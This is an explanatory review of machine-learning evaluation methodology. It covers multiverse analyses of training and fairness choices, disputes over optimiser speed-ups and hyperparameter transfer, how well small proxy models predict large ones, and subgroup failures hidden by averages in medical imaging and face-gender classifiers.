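Bell and colleagues also found that Adam's ε hardly mattered, whereas Cooper and colleagues had found that tuning it removed SGD's advantage. The search ranges may explain the disagreement, because Adam behaves like SGD only when ε is large, and Bell and colleagues tried nothing above 0.0001.

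#### Large batches

In their second case study, Bell and colleagues examined reports that models trained with large batches do worse on test data, a problem known as the generalisation gap. They varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192, along with the learning rate, three network designs and three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy held up with larger batches as long as the learning rate rose too. A model takes fewer steps per pass through the data when batches are large, so it may need bigger steps. After accounting for the learning rate, they found no consistent evidence of a gap.

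The evidence for this interaction is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Bell and colleagues excluded 124 of their 224 training runs because the runs failed or did not reach 99% accuracy on the training data. No model learned anything useful from the third dataset, Tiny ImageNet. They tested for the interaction with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two statistical models. It favoured the model with an interaction by only 1.7 to 1 (1/0.58), or about 3 to 1 without Tiny ImageNet. The plateau's appearance in all three network designs is more persuasive evidence.

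### One model, many fairness scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, used a multiverse analysis to study fairness. Their models used US census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, including the type of model, whether to group ages into bands, and the score cutoff for the final prediction. Combining the options gave 61,440 universes.

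The fairness measure, the equalised odds difference, compares racial groups on two rates: the share of insured people the model correctly identifies, and the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. It is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate, so 0 means the groups have equal rates and 1 is the worst possible score. Most of the models had similar F1 scores, but their fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. The correlation between the two was only 0.15, so a developer could have learned almost nothing about a model's fairness from its F1 score.

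A variance decomposition attributed 77% of the spread in fairness to two decisions:

| Source | Share of the variance |
| --- | --- |
| Stratification of the split between training and test data | 37.5% |
| Score cutoff | 8.1% |
| Interaction between the two | 31.3% |

Stratifying a split means giving both parts the same proportions of some category, such as insured people. A cutoff that singled out 10% of people produced the least fair models when the split was stratified by insurance status alone, but the fairest models on average with any other kind of split. Researchers who changed one decision at a time could easily have missed this.

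A choice as routine as how to split the data may matter this much partly because some groups are very small. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so its rates could depend on a handful of people, and the split determines which of them are in the test set.

Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation. They compared either all racial groups with one another or only the majority with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and tested on everyone or on a subset such as residents of Los Angeles. These choices gave 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under a more favourable one.

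A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing a single prediction, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". They recommend publishing the scores from all the evaluations. They also warn against using a multiverse to choose the fairest design. The best of 61,440 scores is probably partly due to luck, like the best of 25 training runs, and a model with a good score may still cause harm that the measure doesn't capture.

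A sample of the universes can be enough to find the decisions that matter most. Simson and colleagues got almost the same importance values from a random 1% of the universes (about 614) as from the full set, with a correlation of 0.996. The ranking of the many minor decisions was much less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, found that a sample of about 20% was enough on average to estimate how sensitive the outcome was to each decision.

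### Two recent multiverses

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that had used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to label sentences by German politicians. The original researchers found that sentences from left-leaning parties more often expressed "communion" (roughly, warmth and concern for others). They chose DeepSeek-V3 because it had the best F1 score on hand-labelled sentences.

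Linde and colleagues tried 960 combinations of other classifiers, training data, samples of sentences and statistical models. Most estimates pointed in the same direction as the original. But some classifiers often failed to return a usable label, and one language model, Teuken, failed on more than half of the sentences. The failures were unevenly spread across the parties, which could bias the comparison between them. Published studies rarely report such failures, because researchers usually describe only the setup that worked.

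In another field, the conclusions held up much less well. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) reanalysed a study by Cassee and others of how automated testing affects code review in 685 software projects. Only 6 of 3,072 universes (0.2%) reproduced all the study's results. Changing only the length of the time periods the researchers divided the data into altered the outcome in 86.3% of cases, and even changing how they rounded numbers did so in 2%.

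The 0.2% is a strict measure, because a universe had to match the sign and significance of 12 estimates. All six universes that did so used 45-day periods, although the original study used 30-day ones, so the re-run may have differed from the original in some other way. On the two claims about communication between reviewers, about 20% of universes agreed with the original, and few gave opposite results.

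### Who decides what is reasonable?

Researchers still choose which options to include, so a multiverse can be as selective as a single analysis. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a dispute over how teenagers' use of digital technology relates to their well-being. One team ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Another team ran its own on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. The two curves could not settle the dispute because the teams disagreed about which analyses to include.

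Bell and colleagues reply that a range of settings is easier to justify than a single point, and that listing the range makes the assumptions explicit. In their own study of Adam, for example, anyone can see where the range for ε stopped and try larger values. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, proposes asking a group of researchers to suggest the options. Linde and colleagues would have independent experts check the list before anyone runs the analyses. These measures make it harder to tailor a multiverse to a desired conclusion, though the experts may all overlook the same option.

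### Options that should not count equally

The share of universes that support a claim depends on which options the team lists. Rohrer and colleagues warn against treating that share as the probability that the claim is true, an "illusion of probability" that comes naturally to readers. In the fracture example, the new detector leads in 4 of 8 universes, or 50%. If the team had listed three nearly identical ways of counting disputed X-rays as "no fracture", it would lead in 4 of 16, or 25%, although the detectors would be the same. Near-copies of a favourable option can also make a fragile result look robust.

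Poor options can also hide a real effect. In the study of German politicians, most of the confidence intervals included zero when Linde and colleagues took an equal number of sentences from each party. But that sample had only 2,100 sentences, compared with 15,000 in the original. Other things being equal, its intervals would be √(15,000/2,100) = 2.7 times as wide, and many would therefore include zero even if the effect were just as large. Comparing the sizes of the estimates is therefore better than counting how many are significant.

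Some options change the question. A model's fairness among residents of Los Angeles is a different quantity from its fairness across the whole population, and there is no reason to expect the two to match. The spread across the 28 evaluations is good evidence of how much freedom a developer has to choose a flattering number, which is what Simson and colleagues wanted to show. Because it mixes different quantities, it is a poor measure of uncertainty about how fair a model is. Rohrer and colleagues likewise accept mixing different quantities in a critique of what researchers could have reported, but not in an attempt to answer one question.

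The usual remedy is to pool only options that are equally good measures of the same thing, and to drop the others or analyse them separately. Linde and colleagues did this with their two statistical models, but found it hard to decide whether their text classifiers were equivalent. Choosing by F1 score would have excluded most of the classifiers, but an F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier makes more mistakes on one party's sentences than on another's, which matters more for a comparison between parties. They kept all the classifiers and explained why, so readers who disagree can look at a subset of the results.

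### Data outside the multiverse

Suppose the new fracture detector had led in all eight universes. The team would know that its conclusion didn't depend on any of the three decisions, but all eight results would still come from the same hospital's X-rays. If the fractures at that hospital happen to suit the new detector and add two points to its lead, they add those two points in every universe. Averaging the results doesn't remove them, whether there are eight universes or 61,440, because running more analyses doesn't add any patients. Similarly, all 120 analyses of religiosity used answers from the same 275 women.

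Researchers can vary the dataset along with the other choices, as Bell and colleagues did, but agreement between the results then covers only the datasets they include. Bell and colleagues' finding about batch size held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both collections of small labelled images. The failure on Tiny ImageNet left the finding untested on anything else.

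## Do small experiments predict large ones?

Most comparisons of training methods also use a single model size, usually a small one. Training a large language model can take millions of processor-hours, so developers rely on small proxy models.

Suppose method A reaches a lower loss than method B in a model with 100 million parameters, so the developers use A in a model with 10 billion. The size of A's lead can change, but the choice is right only if A still has the lower loss in the large model. The lead may have been noise, or the hyperparameters may suit A in the small model and B in the large one. Something else may change along with size, such as the number of examples per step or how many times the model is trained on the same text. Or A itself may work less well in large models, as seems to have happened with HybridNorm, which did well at 1.2 billion parameters and diverged at 3 billion.

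When a result from small models doesn't hold in a large one, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the model's size or poor tuning, because tuning a large model is too expensive for almost everyone. A dispute over optimisers is largely about this distinction.

### How much faster are the new optimisers?

An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, sets the size of each weight's step separately. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo instead treat a layer's weights as a matrix and compute the whole update together, so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Developers of new optimisers have often claimed a twofold speed-up, meaning that AdamW needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss.

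Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested such claims by tuning AdamW and ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. This method can miss an improvement that requires two changes at once. For larger models, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted between settings. At 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted those values with a formula fitted to the smaller models.

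They traced many of the claimed twofold speed-ups to weak baselines. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. No rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Giving every optimiser the same settings was also unfair, since AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1 and Lion, another optimiser, with about 0.6. The matrix-based optimisers were the fastest, but their speed-up fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was 66.98%, no better than AdamW's 67.15%.

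Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline in the speed-up. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on a 190-million-parameter model and used a theoretical rule to adjust the settings for larger models. When they instead left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged, the speed-up quickly vanished as the models grew.

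| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Tokens per step (batch size) | At least 400,000 | About 120,000 |
| Settings for the largest model | Formula fitted to tuned smaller models | Theoretical rule applied to one tuned small model |
| Speed-up of matrix-based optimisers | Falls from 1.3–1.4 to 1.1 | About 1.4 at every size |

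The longer training runs probably don't explain the lower figure, because Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up at a given size grew with the amount of training text.

### A small loss is a lot of compute

Speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.1 look far apart, but the losses behind them are close together. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, roughly as:

L ∝ C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and α can be as low as 0.05 for language models. For small changes, the relative change in compute is therefore the relative change in loss divided by α. A 2% difference in loss corresponds to 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, or 40% more compute. (The exact figure is nearer 50%, because the approximation gets worse as the change grows.)

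A speed-up of 1.4 lowers the loss by about 1.7%, and a speed-up of 1.1 lowers it by about 0.5%. The two studies' results therefore differ by about 1.2% of the loss, or 0.036 if the loss is 3. Slightly wrong settings can easily raise the loss by that much. Wen and colleagues found that doubling SOAP's learning rate could eliminate its lead over another optimiser.

### How settings should change with size

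*Hyperparameter transfer* means finding the best settings for small models and extrapolating them to large ones. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes it as the solution to a practical problem, that tuning the largest models directly is prohibitively expensive. Qiu and colleagues used µP (maximal update parameterisation), which sets the learning rate so that one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount regardless of the model's width.

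Suppose a unit has 512 inputs, each about 1, and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output. The output rises by about 512 × 0.001, or 0.5. With 2,048 inputs, the same learning rate would raise it by about 2, so the rate has to fall to 0.00025 to keep the rise at 0.5. The learning rate for AdamW should therefore be proportional to 1/width. Muon limits the size of the update to the whole matrix, so its learning rate for a square matrix can stay the same.

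The second part of the rule concerns weight decay. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should be proportional to 1/width. AdamW's learning rate already falls as width grows, so its weight decay can stay constant, but Muon's learning rate stays the same, so its weight decay has to fall. A team that keeps weight decay constant for both optimisers puts Muon at a disadvantage that grows with width. When Qiu and colleagues gave Muon a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

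That is close to the figure Wen and colleagues reported, but the cause can't be exactly the same, because they did retune Muon's learning rate as the models grew. Weight decay is a more likely cause, because they stopped retuning it for Muon after one value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in each of their first six settings, none with a model larger than 520 million parameters. They checked the settings predicted for 1.2 billion parameters against a full search, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues checked all their optimisers on larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found no better settings.

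*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives this explanation some support. It replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than ordinary AdamW, while plain Muon was only about 10% faster. But Hyperball can help Adam too. On one public benchmark, it cut the steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875 and left Muon's at 3,325. Some of the 20–30% may therefore come from Hyperball rather than Muon.

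Shared settings can even give the wrong trend. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compared two versions of Muon with different weight decay rules. With shared settings, the newer version's lead shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte (a measure of loss) as the models grew eightfold. When each version was tuned, the lead was much smaller but grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The largest model used only 15 million parameters per token, so the growth may not continue in models of ordinary size.

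### Does batch size explain the disagreements?

A third large comparison ranked the optimisers differently. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models with 11 optimisers. AdEMAMix and MARS, which modify AdamW without using matrices, performed best on their largest ordinary model, which had 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues had found that Muon and SOAP beat MARS.

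Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour AdEMAMix and MARS because both average out noise. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on 124-million-parameter models with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, well below the minimum of 400,000 in Wen and colleagues' study.

MARS, however, did badly with the smallest batches in Semenov and colleagues' experiments and rose to second place when they increased the batch to 262,000 tokens. It was still near the top at 720 million parameters, with batches of a million tokens. So Wen and colleagues' other explanation, that the learning rates were too low, seems more likely here. Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002, based partly on smaller experiments, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best at 520 million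 parameters. Repeating the 720-million-parameter comparison with higher rates would test this.

Batch size can still change which optimiser is best. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimisers at every batch size, with a fixed budget of 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best from 128,000 to a million tokens per batch, but at two million it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. They explain such reversals with a simplified model of training, in which an optimiser that takes larger steps in flat directions makes faster progress but also amplifies noise. It may therefore do better than other optimisers only when batches are large enough to average out most of the noise.

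This is a problem for proxies because large models usually train with larger batches. A scaling rule may not solve it. Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to a new batch size in language models, and the best one differed from the best rule for image classifiers. Training length also matters. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that, with µP, the learning rate for narrow models also worked for wide ones, but longer runs still needed lower rates.

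### What would settle the dispute

The two main studies agree that matrix-based optimisers give a speed-up of at most about 1.4 times over well-tuned AdamW in this range of sizes, and that some speed-up remains above a billion parameters. They also show that poor settings can hide the speed-up entirely or produce a false one. They disagree about how the speed-up changes with model size, which matters most to anyone training a larger model.

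A scaling law that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This is weak evidence. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted the usual formula to each optimiser separately:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five values come from the fit. Leaving out one run at a time changed those values drastically. For AdamW, A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. A larger A with a larger α gives almost the same curve over the sizes tested, but the curves can separate beyond them. Volkova and colleagues get steadier fits by giving all the optimisers the same exponents. But this treats each optimiser's advantage as a constant multiple of model size and data, which comes close to assuming that the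 advantage lasts at larger scales.

A direct test would repeat Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter Muon runs with lower weight decay. If the speed-up rose to about 1.4, the decline would have been a tuning problem. If it stayed near 1.1 after a full search for both optimisers, tuning would no longer explain the decline well. Predicting the result at 7 billion parameters would still require a comparison near that size, with the same batch size for both optimisers, several seeds, and enough variation in the settings to show that neither could do better.

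Existing evidence from larger models favours Muon but doesn't measure its speed-up. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, on 3 trillion tokens. With the same batch size, Muon beat AdamW on 9 of 12 benchmarks. They set Muon's learning rate so that its updates had the same average size as AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect, so Muon might have done better with other settings. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon, which suggests that it did well in their tests.

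Khona and colleagues also found that the standard version of SOAP can make training unstable because it relies on slightly outdated gradient statistics. A 621-million-parameter model recovered from early spikes in its loss, but an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. A developer who looked only at the small model's final loss would have missed the problem, although the spikes were visible in the training curve.

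### Ranking training data

Small models are often fairly good at predicting which training data will suit a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Small models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute than the 760-million-parameter target model, but the datasets that gave them higher losses generally gave the target higher losses too. The smallest models had 19 times fewer parameters than the target and used 370 times less compute. Their losses still tracked the target's well on four of the tests, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

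Some of the ten datasets came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, so the differences between them were probably large. Developers more often choose between similar recipes. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this kind of choice by training 1,050 models, covering 25 recipes, 14 model sizes and 3 seeds. They counted how often a small model's results correctly predicted which of two recipes would give a 1-billion-parameter model higher average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

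Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two recipes about 80% of the time. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 240 were ranked correctly, compared with the 150 expected from guessing. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run took about 0.15² = 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Some of the mistakes probably involved recipes that were nearly tied, since for some recipes the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks.

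Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of fitting a trend to results from several small model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than relying on a single size. The choice of benchmark made more difference. Very small models could predict the better recipe for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even nearly complete runs of the target model were barely useful.

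Magnusson and colleagues also got better predictions from small models on several benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. If better data raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.2 while a wrong answer stays at 0.5, accuracy doesn't reflect the improvement, because the model still picks the wrong answer. Using such measures, they correctly predicted more than 80% of the choices on five benchmarks with 0.01% of the target's compute. Khaddaj and colleagues found that proxies could predict a large model's loss on a test even when the proxies' own answers were no better than guesses.

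*Olmix* (2026) measured the rank correlation between proxy and target results for mixtures of data sources, again with a 1-billion-parameter target. The correlation was above 0.89 for proxies of at least 15 million parameters and 0.73 for proxies of 1 million. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the larger proxies put about 86% of pairs of mixtures in the right order, and the 1-million-parameter proxies about 77%. The very low learning rates that Wang and colleagues recommend for proxies might improve these rankings.

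### When good data runs out

These rankings are less reliable when the large model has to repeat its data. Suppose a developer has 120 million tokens of high-quality text and wants it to make up 10% of a training run of 9.6 billion tokens. The model will train on that text eight times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long, the same mixture uses only half of the text and repeats none of it. The trial therefore overestimates how much the high-quality text will help in the full run, where repetition makes it less useful.

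Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, corrected for this by shrinking the high-quality dataset along with the trial. In the example, the developer would keep only 7.5 million of its tokens, so the model would again see each one eight times. They tested the method on a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of Wikipedia articles and web text. The estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points in an ordinary short trial and by 10 in a corrected one. For a 30-million-parameter model, however, the correction increased the error from 25 points to 55.

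The trial and full runs in that study used models of the same size. If the proxy is smaller, matching the number of repetitions may not be enough, because the amount of repetition a model can take before its results suffer can vary with its size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss when trained on Wikipedia-derived text 36 times than when trained on it 24 times. For an 80-million-parameter model, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24.

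Repetition can also reverse a decision about filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. A model that trains on 10 billion tokens goes through the unfiltered text about 15 times and the strictly filtered text about 700 times. The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six when compute was low. It gave the best results only in models of at least 330 million parameters trained with enough compute, so a developer who used a 15-million-parameter proxy would have rejected it. Mohri and colleagues found a similar reversal with larger text samples and models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they tested only one filter at those sizes.

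The best mixture can also shift with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with more factual text and less mathematics and code. The shift may not matter much when the proxy is close to the target in size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture for a late stage of training, chosen using an 8-billion-parameter model, beat a hand-tuned mixture in a 16-billion-parameter model, though a search at the larger size might have found a better one.

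## What does performance by subgroup reveal that an average hides?

A detector that finds 98% of all fractures may miss far more than 2% of a rare kind, because rare cases barely change the overall figure. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, gives two reasons to score each kind of case separately. Doing so can identify groups of patients whom the model serves worse, and it can expose technical failures, such as poor results on images from one type of scanner.

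### An average is a weighted sum

Suppose a test set divides into k slices that don't overlap and together cover every case. The overall score is then

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k

where s_i is the score on slice i and w_i is that slice's share of the cases. This holds for any score that is an average over cases, such as accuracy. It also holds for sensitivity, where the only cases that count are those with the condition.

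*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) broke down the results of a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist on the team labelled the fractures by their location on the thigh bone. A cervical fracture crosses the narrow neck of the bone, just below the hip joint. The last column of the table below gives each miss rate multiplied by the number of cases.

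| Location | Cases | Sensitivity | Fractures missed (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subcapital | 169 | 0.987 | 2.2 |
| Cervical | 81 | 0.911 | 7.2 |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 0.957 | 1.2 |
| All fractures | 643 | 0.981 | 12.2 |

The four locations add up to only 598 cases, so 45 fractures have no location in the table. The weighted average of the 598 is still 0.981:

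(169 × 0.987 + 81 × 0.911 + 319 × 0.997 + 29 × 0.957) / 598 = 0.981

Cervical fractures make up 14% of these cases but about 62% of the misses. The overall figure largely hides this because the detector does so well on pertrochanteric fractures, which make up more than half of the cases. It could also hide a much worse failure, since sensitivity across the four locations would still have been 0.934 if the detector had missed all 29 subtrochanteric fractures.

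The radiologist also sorted the fractures by how visible or displaced they were. Sensitivity was at least 0.983 for displaced fractures but 0.900 for the 38 subtle ones, which are presumably also the ones a doctor is most likely to overlook.

### Reweighting the slices

As in the earlier example of portable scanners, slice scores allow a rough forecast for a hospital with a different mix of cases. Suppose cervical fractures make up half of the cases there, and the other three locations keep their proportions to one another. The combined sensitivity for those three is 0.991, so the expected sensitivity is

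0.5 × 0.911 + 0.5 × 0.991 = 0.951

The same detector would miss 4.9% of fractures instead of 1.9%. The calculation again assumes that the score within each slice stays constant, which may not be true at a new site.

The forecast is also less certain than the original figure of 0.981, which is uncertain by only about 1 point. The sensitivity for cervical fractures comes from only 81 cases, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. Giving that subgroup half of the weight adds half of its uncertainty to the forecast, for a range of roughly 0.92 to 0.98.

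### Hidden stratification

The detector's original labels recorded only whether an X-ray showed a fracture, so nobody could have calculated these figures from them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it "hidden stratification" when data contains unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's performance. They found it where a subset was rare, had unreliable labels or differed only subtly from normal images, and where the model could rely on a misleading clue.

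A model can score worse on a common subset than on a rare one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a model to sort X-rays of arms and hands into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware such as screws and plates (11% of the abnormal class), and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (43% of the abnormal class). Joint disease is harder to see than hardware, and only 60% of the joint-disease cases in the dataset were labelled abnormal.

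They describe three ways to find such subsets:

- **Schema completion** means listing the important subsets in advance and labelling the test cases accordingly, as the radiologist did for hip fractures. It lets a professional body set a common standard, but it takes a lot of work and can't reveal a subset that nobody thought to list.
- **Error auditing** means looking through the model's mistakes for patterns. It needs fewer labels, but the auditor has to notice the pattern, which is difficult if the subset is rare.
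- **Algorithmic measurement** means searching automatically for groups of similar cases with high error rates. A person still has to work out what the cases in a group have in common.

### The chest-drain problem

The paper's most worrying result came from an error audit, in which a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model had missed cases of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Many of the missed cases were in patients without a chest drain, a tube doctors often insert to treat the condition.

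A radiologist labelled which test images showed a chest drain. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one, compared with 0.87 overall. A drain is evidence that a doctor has already found the pneumothorax, so the model did best on the patients who least needed it. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients.

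Reweighting these AUCs to estimate performance at a hospital with fewer drains would be wrong, because an AUC compares pairs of X-rays, and the two X-rays in a pair can come from different slices. The published AUCs for the two slices also don't average to 0.87.

When the model flagged an X-ray, it was also right more often if the patient had a drain (90% of the time) than if they didn't (60%). This is weaker evidence than the AUCs, because pneumothorax is probably much more common among patients with drains, which would make any model's flags more reliable for them.

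Newer models have shown the same pattern. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) examined small pneumothoraces using linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on a model's existing internal features. Most models did well when a chest tube was present, but none did better than random guessing without one.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, found a much smaller gap when they trained similar classifiers on MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and text. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they seem to have compared X-rays that show a drain only with each other, and a drain can't help a model tell those apart. MedCLIP could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap. Pedersen and colleagues also used automatic drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax,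 and these labels missed a visible drain in three of the five images the team inspected.

Chest drains can also create a performance gap between groups of patients. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other, but the difference was no longer significant when the same proportion of each sex had drains.

### Gender Shades and later audits

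The best-known subgroup audit concerned commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's did best overall:

| Group | Share of the photographs (%) | Microsoft's error rate (%) |
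| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.3 |

Grouping people by only one attribute would have understated the problem. The error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, about half the rate for darker-skinned women. For the other two companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women was nearly 35%.

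Older benchmarks contained too few darker-skinned women to reveal this. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, while 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If the error rates in the table are applied to IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies responded to the original audit by releasing new versions within seven months, and that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group, compared with overall rates of 8.7% and 6.6%.

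The fixes didn't fully carry over to other faces. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested gender prediction on 6,579 photographs of cricketers. Microsoft's product was correct for 98.2% of the photographs overall, but for only 88.4% of those showing women from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies. These women made up 5.6% of the photographs but about 37% of the errors. Face++ was correct for only 61.3% of the same women. Microsoft had announced in 2022 that it was retiring its gender prediction feature.

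Breaking results down by both skin type and gender may still hide failures. *CIFA* (2026) found that evaluating gender classifiers by demographic group alone can miss large failures that occur when images of a group also involve conditions such as poor lighting, blur or facial accessories.

### Two models that never found a pneumothorax

Researchers often compare medical vision–language models, which answer written questions about images, by their average accuracy across many diagnoses. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, broke this average down for five small open models. They asked yes-or-no questions about seven findings in X-rays from ChestX-ray14. They drew 72 X-rays for each of the 84 combinations of sex (two), age band (three), finding (seven) and correct answer (yes or no), which gave 6,048 questions. For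 each finding, 432 X-rays showed it and 432 didn't.

This balance prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "no". Such a model would have been about 97% accurate on the part of ChestX-ray14 that Pedersen and colleagues used for training, where only 3.1% of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, but it scores 50% on the balanced questions.

One model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to almost everything. The others found these percentages of the positive cases:

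| Finding | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis (part of a lung not filling with air) | 94.7 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 1.9 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 73.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 29.2 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 78.7 | 70.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 60.4 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| Mass | 46.1 | 61.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
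| Nodule | 43.3 | 53.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Accuracy on all questions* | 69.8 | 62.0 | 53.4 | 51.8 |

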